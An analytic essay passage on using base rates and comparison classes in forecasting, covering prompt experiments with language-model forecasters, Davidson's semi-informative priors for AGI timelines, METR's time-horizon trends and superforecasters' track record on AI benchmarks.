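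Schoenegger and colleagues took the score for each answer and subtracted the score the same model got on the same question with the control prompt. They then fitted a mixed-effects model to allow for differences in how much room for improvement each question and model left. The table gives the results for the base-rate prompts and for the only two prompts that differed significantly from the control. A negative change means greater accuracy, and the p-values are corrected for testing 37 prompts.

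| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.028 | .13 |
| Base Rate First | −0.022 | .25 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.008 | .57 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.060 | < .001 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.066 | < .001 |

The paper understates the evidence for the base-rate prompts. The p-values in its table were already corrected, but the paper presents them as uncorrected and corrects them again, which gives .77 for all three prompts. The published z-scores give uncorrected p-values of about .01 for Frequency-Based Reasoning and .04 for Base Rate First, the two prompts with the largest estimated benefits of all 37. A researcher who had planned to test only the three base-rate prompts would have found weak evidence that they help.

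A simpler analysis in the same paper found significant improvements from both prompts, even after correction (p = .02 and .04). But it treated the roughly 390 answers to each prompt as independent, even though they came from four models answering the same 100 questions. The check-box analysis had the same flaw.

If the effects are real, they are modest. The models' average scores were between 0.42 and 0.45, not much better than the 0.50 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Base Rate First improved the scores by about 5%, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 10%. This is close to the gain people got from the project's whole lesson. The questions may have limited this improvement, since some were about whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, or whether an average interest rate would rise over a week. Past frequencies are unlikely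 to move a forecaster's estimate far from 50% on the temperature question.

The gains shrank in a second experiment, in which the researchers combined the most promising prompts and added two models trained to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. Combining Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning improved scores by only 0.008, and combining it with step-by-step reasoning made no difference. None of the combinations was significantly better than the control. Since the questions were the same 100 as before, luck had probably inflated the earlier results, although the advice may also have helped the reasoning models less.

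The Bayesian prompt failed even though it also begins with something like a base rate. It told the model to start from a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge, then update it for each new piece of information. The resulting forecasts were, on average, 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 16 for Base Rate First and 13 for the control. The researchers supplied no news, so the models had to generate their own reasons to update. They may well have counted the same consideration several times, as people also risk doing when they adjust a base rate.

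### Base rates in the forecasting systems of 2026

Developers still tell their systems to start with base rates. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The models forecast each event as of several dates, and could search only the news published by each date. All three prompts include a step called "Set the outside view first", which tells the model to find a base rate, anchor its first estimate there, and move away only as far as the evidence justifies.

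The prompts give the formula 1 − exp(−kt/n) for adjusting the rate to the time left, where k events occurred in n years and t years remain. For three events in five years, with four months left, the formula gives 18%. Counting four-month periods, as in the China Sea example, gives 20% if each event falls in a different period.

Ye and colleagues kept the outside-view step in every condition, so their study didn't test whether it helps. They did vary the models' access to evidence, which made a large difference. Without research tools, the 12 models had an average Brier score of 0.76 on the tournament's scale of 0 to 2, barely better than the 0.77 they would have scored by giving every possible answer the same probability. With search and other tools, all 12 models improved, bringing the average to 0.63. The best model scored 0.55, still worse than the market's forecasts at 0.50, though the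 market may have had information that the news archive lacked.

Base rates may have looked nearly worthless without news partly because the researchers had removed events where the market probability of the right answer was already close to 100%. A low base rate often does well on such events. Most of the remaining questions had more than two possible answers, which makes a suitable class harder to find. The experiment does show that adjusting for new evidence matters a great deal on questions like these. Between one forecast date and the next, the models with tools improved by 0.071 when the most new evidence had appeared and by 0.007 when the least had.

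Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to forecast by rewarding it for good Brier scores. Their prompts repeat the outside-view step almost word for word. The two projects share a lead researcher, so the repetition reflects one team's practice and isn't independent support for the method. The training improved the model's score on the Forecast-Dojo events from 0.731 to 0.626. The experiments varied the number of forecast dates, how rewards were calculated and the evidence available, but again did not vary the outside-view step.

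One of those experiments does bear on how forecasters should adjust after starting from a base rate. The researchers gave the original and trained models the same articles and the same prompt, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Practice with feedback had therefore taught the trained model something about turning evidence into probabilities that the prompt alone had not.

In a third project, *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with two simple baselines that used no language model and ignored the details of each case. One of the baselines was built on past frequencies. The researchers took five real news stories, including a US tariff dispute and a threatened stock-exchange delisting, and changed the names and dates so that the models couldn't recognize them. They then asked the models how likely various later developments were and when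 they would happen. All six models did better than both baselines. One would expect this if the details of a story carry useful information and the models can use some of it.

The size of such a gap is difficult to interpret, because the benchmark's calibration score penalizes forecasters for giving accurate base rates. It uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, not the squared difference. If an event has a 20% chance and nobody can know more than that, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, for a score of 68 out of 100. One who says 0% has an expected error of only 0.20 and scores 80. Wang and colleagues found that the models kept the same order under the Brier score, so their ranking looks sound. But a frequency baseline that gives cautious probabilities will lose points on the main scale even when those probabilities are correct.

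## Using comparison classes for questions about AI, 2019–2026

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that people who forecast AI should use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. He relied partly on the year 4 check boxes and partly on a tournament for political experts that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, where statistical models and simple extrapolations of each case's trend beat all the experts.

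The older tournament is weaker support than it looks, because extending a trend differs from counting similar cases. The Good Judgment Project taught the two separately, as the H and the C of CHAMP. Kokotajlo also ranked the outside view lower than his advice suggests. His companion summary, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, lists 15 things associated with good forecasts, roughly in order of importance and confidence, and the outside view is twelfth, behind intelligence, teamwork and time spent deliberating.

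Kokotajlo acknowledged that the Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about geopolitics and looked a few years ahead at most. In the older tournament, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years out. He still expected the lessons to carry over, because geopolitical questions are varied and people who did well on one type tended to do well on others. This argument is reasonable for forecasting skill in general but less convincing for comparison classes, since even a very good forecaster needs some relevant cases to count. A superforecaster he interviewed thought it fairly easy to predict that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, but very hard to predict when new technologies would appear.

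### Events that recur

Many questions about AI resemble those in the tournament. Votes on AI bills, lawsuits against AI companies, and releases of new models all happen often enough for a forecaster to count past cases. A forecaster can compare an AI bill with every bill the same legislature has considered, then adjust for the AI bill's sponsors and opponents.

Suppose a company has released five major models in 24 months, and the question is whether it will release another in the next three. The date of the last release is more useful here than the count, because companies don't release models at random. If this one usually leaves four to six months between models, the chance is close to zero a week after a release and close to 100% five months after one. The count alone gives an expected 5 × 3/24 = 0.625 releases in three months. If releases were random, the chance of at least one would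 be 1 − e^(−0.625), or 46%, regardless of when the last one came.

Growth can cause larger errors. Suppose plaintiffs filed 2, 4, 8 and 16 lawsuits of some kind in four successive years. A forecast for the fifth year would be 7.5 based on the average, 16 based on the latest year, and 32 if the number doubled again. In a field that grows this quickly, the older years may have little in common with the next one.

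### A technology with no precedent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has never been built, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Tom Davidson tried to find one anyway in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort the field puts in each year and that it hasn't yet succeeded. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

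In the simplest version of his model, each year is a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the estimated chance is 1/m in the first year, it falls to 1/(m + n) after n years of failure, because every failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. It falls more slowly when m is large, since a person who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

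To get the chance of success within the next k years, multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

k / (m + n + k − 1).

Davidson counted 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, which left 16 years until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 16/379, or 4.2%, if m is 300, and 16/179, or 8.9%, if m is 100. If m is 2, the calculation becomes Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for people who know nothing about the subject, and the chance is 20%. Davidson rejected this value of m because it implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

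He used four comparison classes to choose m. The last column below applies the formula to each.

| Comparison class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
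| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

The choice of class largely determines the answer. Davidson had his best data for mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least informative of the four classes. He considered the first class the most informative, but his evidence for it was a list of 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. A list of successes makes research look easier than it is, so he lowered his cautious estimate. Even within the first class, the forecasts in the table differ by a factor of 24.

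The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson also tried using either researcher-years or increases in computing power as trials. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would take place by 2036, and the estimated chance of AGI by then rose by a factor of two to four. After combining several versions, he settled on about 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

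Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, though he accepted that some people would consider this the most important evidence. As a result, the calendar-year version behaves oddly after 2020. If m is 300, five more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369, even though AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in those years. He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using other evidence, and for AGI forecasts made in 2026, most of the useful information is in that other evidence.

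### Extending a trend

When a capability has been improving steadily, a forecaster can use its past rate of improvement instead of a count of events. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon was about an hour and that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The more recent data suggested a doubling time of about four months.

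If a time horizon starts at h and doubles every d months, after t months it will be h × 2^(t/d). For November 2026, 20 months later, the two doubling times give very different forecasts:

- Seven months: 1 × 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours
- Four months: 1 × 2^(20/4), or 32 hours

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The faster trend came much closer to this figure. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes a doubling time of 4.2 months. The comparison is loose, because METR measured the later figure on a new, harder set of tasks. METR also reported a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached 47 hours over the same 20 months. Either progress sped up during that period or the old and new figures aren't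 exactly comparable.

The choice of past period affected the forecasts far more than the precision of the starting figure. Starting from 50 minutes instead of an hour would have lowered both forecasts by a sixth, while switching from the slower trend to the faster one multiplied the forecast by more than four. The years since 2019 provided more data, but the most recent models were more like the ones to come. Choosing between all hardcover novels and an author's last three involves the same trade-off.

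The latest trend is not always the best one to use, because a short run of data can show fast growth by chance. In March 2025 a careful forecaster could reasonably have preferred the longer record, but should still have reported both numbers. The range of 7 to 32 hours included the eventual result. Its geometric midpoint, 15 hours, was too low by a factor of 1.8, while the forecast from the seven-month trend alone was too low by a factor of almost four.

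### AI questions in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity and nearer-term developments in technology. By the time of its 2025 accuracy review, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

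| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The four surprises all came from the same advances in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. Still, the superforecasters' average of 9.7% is poor for a group chosen for its accuracy.

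The forecasters' pessimism about AI didn't extend to climate technology. For the 2024 price of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both climate technology and AI, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

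Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either an algorithm that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of AI benchmarks, so the overall result doesn't show which simple method suits AI.

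Evidence from other contests suggests using trends as the comparison class. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close, or fairly close, on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench. Based on the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, Epoch AI suspects that many focused on the test's difficulty instead of extending its existing trend. They may also have expected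 companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

### Whether base rates misled the forecasters

Base rates may partly explain the superforecasters' low estimates in 2022. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar quotes teams' rationales for their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. One team said its members disagreed mainly about whether to extend very recent trends or take a longer view that included some 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. Several teams cited the failed predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others.

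This argument uses a comparison class of past predictions about AI rather than past AI results. A long record of premature predictions is a good reason to distrust the next enthusiast, but it is much less useful for forecasting next year's score on a mathematics test when forecasters can extrapolate from earlier scores.

Other rationales used track records to argue the opposite. One team noted that machine-learning research had recently reached milestones sooner than expected, and that computer scientists had often solved seemingly impossible problems within a decade or two. The same team compared AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work, but an analogy with a single case can't provide a base rate.

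The passages Hadshar quotes rarely involve counting. One team did cite Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036, alongside higher estimates from other methods. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters also gave answers that a consistent base rate would have ruled out. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

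Teams therefore used the outside view, often loosely, on questions about the distant future. We can only guess whether the same reasoning produced the low forecasts for the Olympiad and the benchmarks. Distrust of AI hype probably played a part, but forecasters could also have made the inside-view mistake of overestimating how hard the technical problems were.

### Choosing a class that suits you

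The 2022 rationales illustrate an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Kokotajlo quoted in 2019. People who disagree can play "reference class tennis", each insisting on the comparison class that supports their view. Yudkowsky argued that if there is no agreed set of similar cases, forecasters have to think about causes to decide which similarities matter, which means using the inside view anyway. On AGI, a sceptic can point to decades of failed predictions and an optimist to technologies that determined researchers eventually built, without either making an arithmetical mistake.

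Discussion doesn't reliably settle such disputes. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Different comparison classes may be one reason, though the two sides also disagreed about how AI works and what it could do.

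In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo made the related complaint that people used "outside view" for trend extrapolation, trusting experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved comparison classes. The other methods gained credibility from tournament evidence that didn't support them. He recommended replacing the term with the name of the specific method, but he still favoured comparison classes and gave Davidson's use of four as an example of using them properly.

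Some readers thought he had gone too far, and replied that "outside view" still usefully distinguishes reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about how something works. That seems right as a description, but a forecaster who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" should be able to say which cases they counted. Otherwise, the tournament results are no reason to believe the forecaster.

The best reply to the tennis objection is to use several classes and publish the whole range. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters often combined classes, and Davidson recommended weighting each by its relevance. A forecaster can also update the weights as years pass without success. In Davidson's model, the chance of no success in the first n years is (m − 1)/(m + n − 1). Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to m = 50, 300 and 3,000, the values Davidson drew from ambitious research fields.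 The chance of 64 years without success would be 43%, 82% and 98%, so by the end of 2020 the weights should have shifted to 19%, 37% and 44%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2%, compared with 5.7% if the weights had stayed equal. The forecaster should also report that the three values separately give 12%, 4.2% and 0.5%, because the combined figure hides how much the forecast depends on m.

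This makes it harder to pick a convenient class, but whoever draws up the list can still do so. Forecasters in the original tournament could also choose their own classes, and the best did very well without a formal rule for choosing. But they usually learned within months whether their choices had worked. Forecasters get similar feedback when they predict a benchmark result a year ahead, but not when they predict AGI decades ahead.

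AI Impacts describes Tetlock's proposed remedy, which is to break a distant question into precise, short-term ones that bear on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away. But so far, short-term results have done little to settle the long-term disputes. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe.
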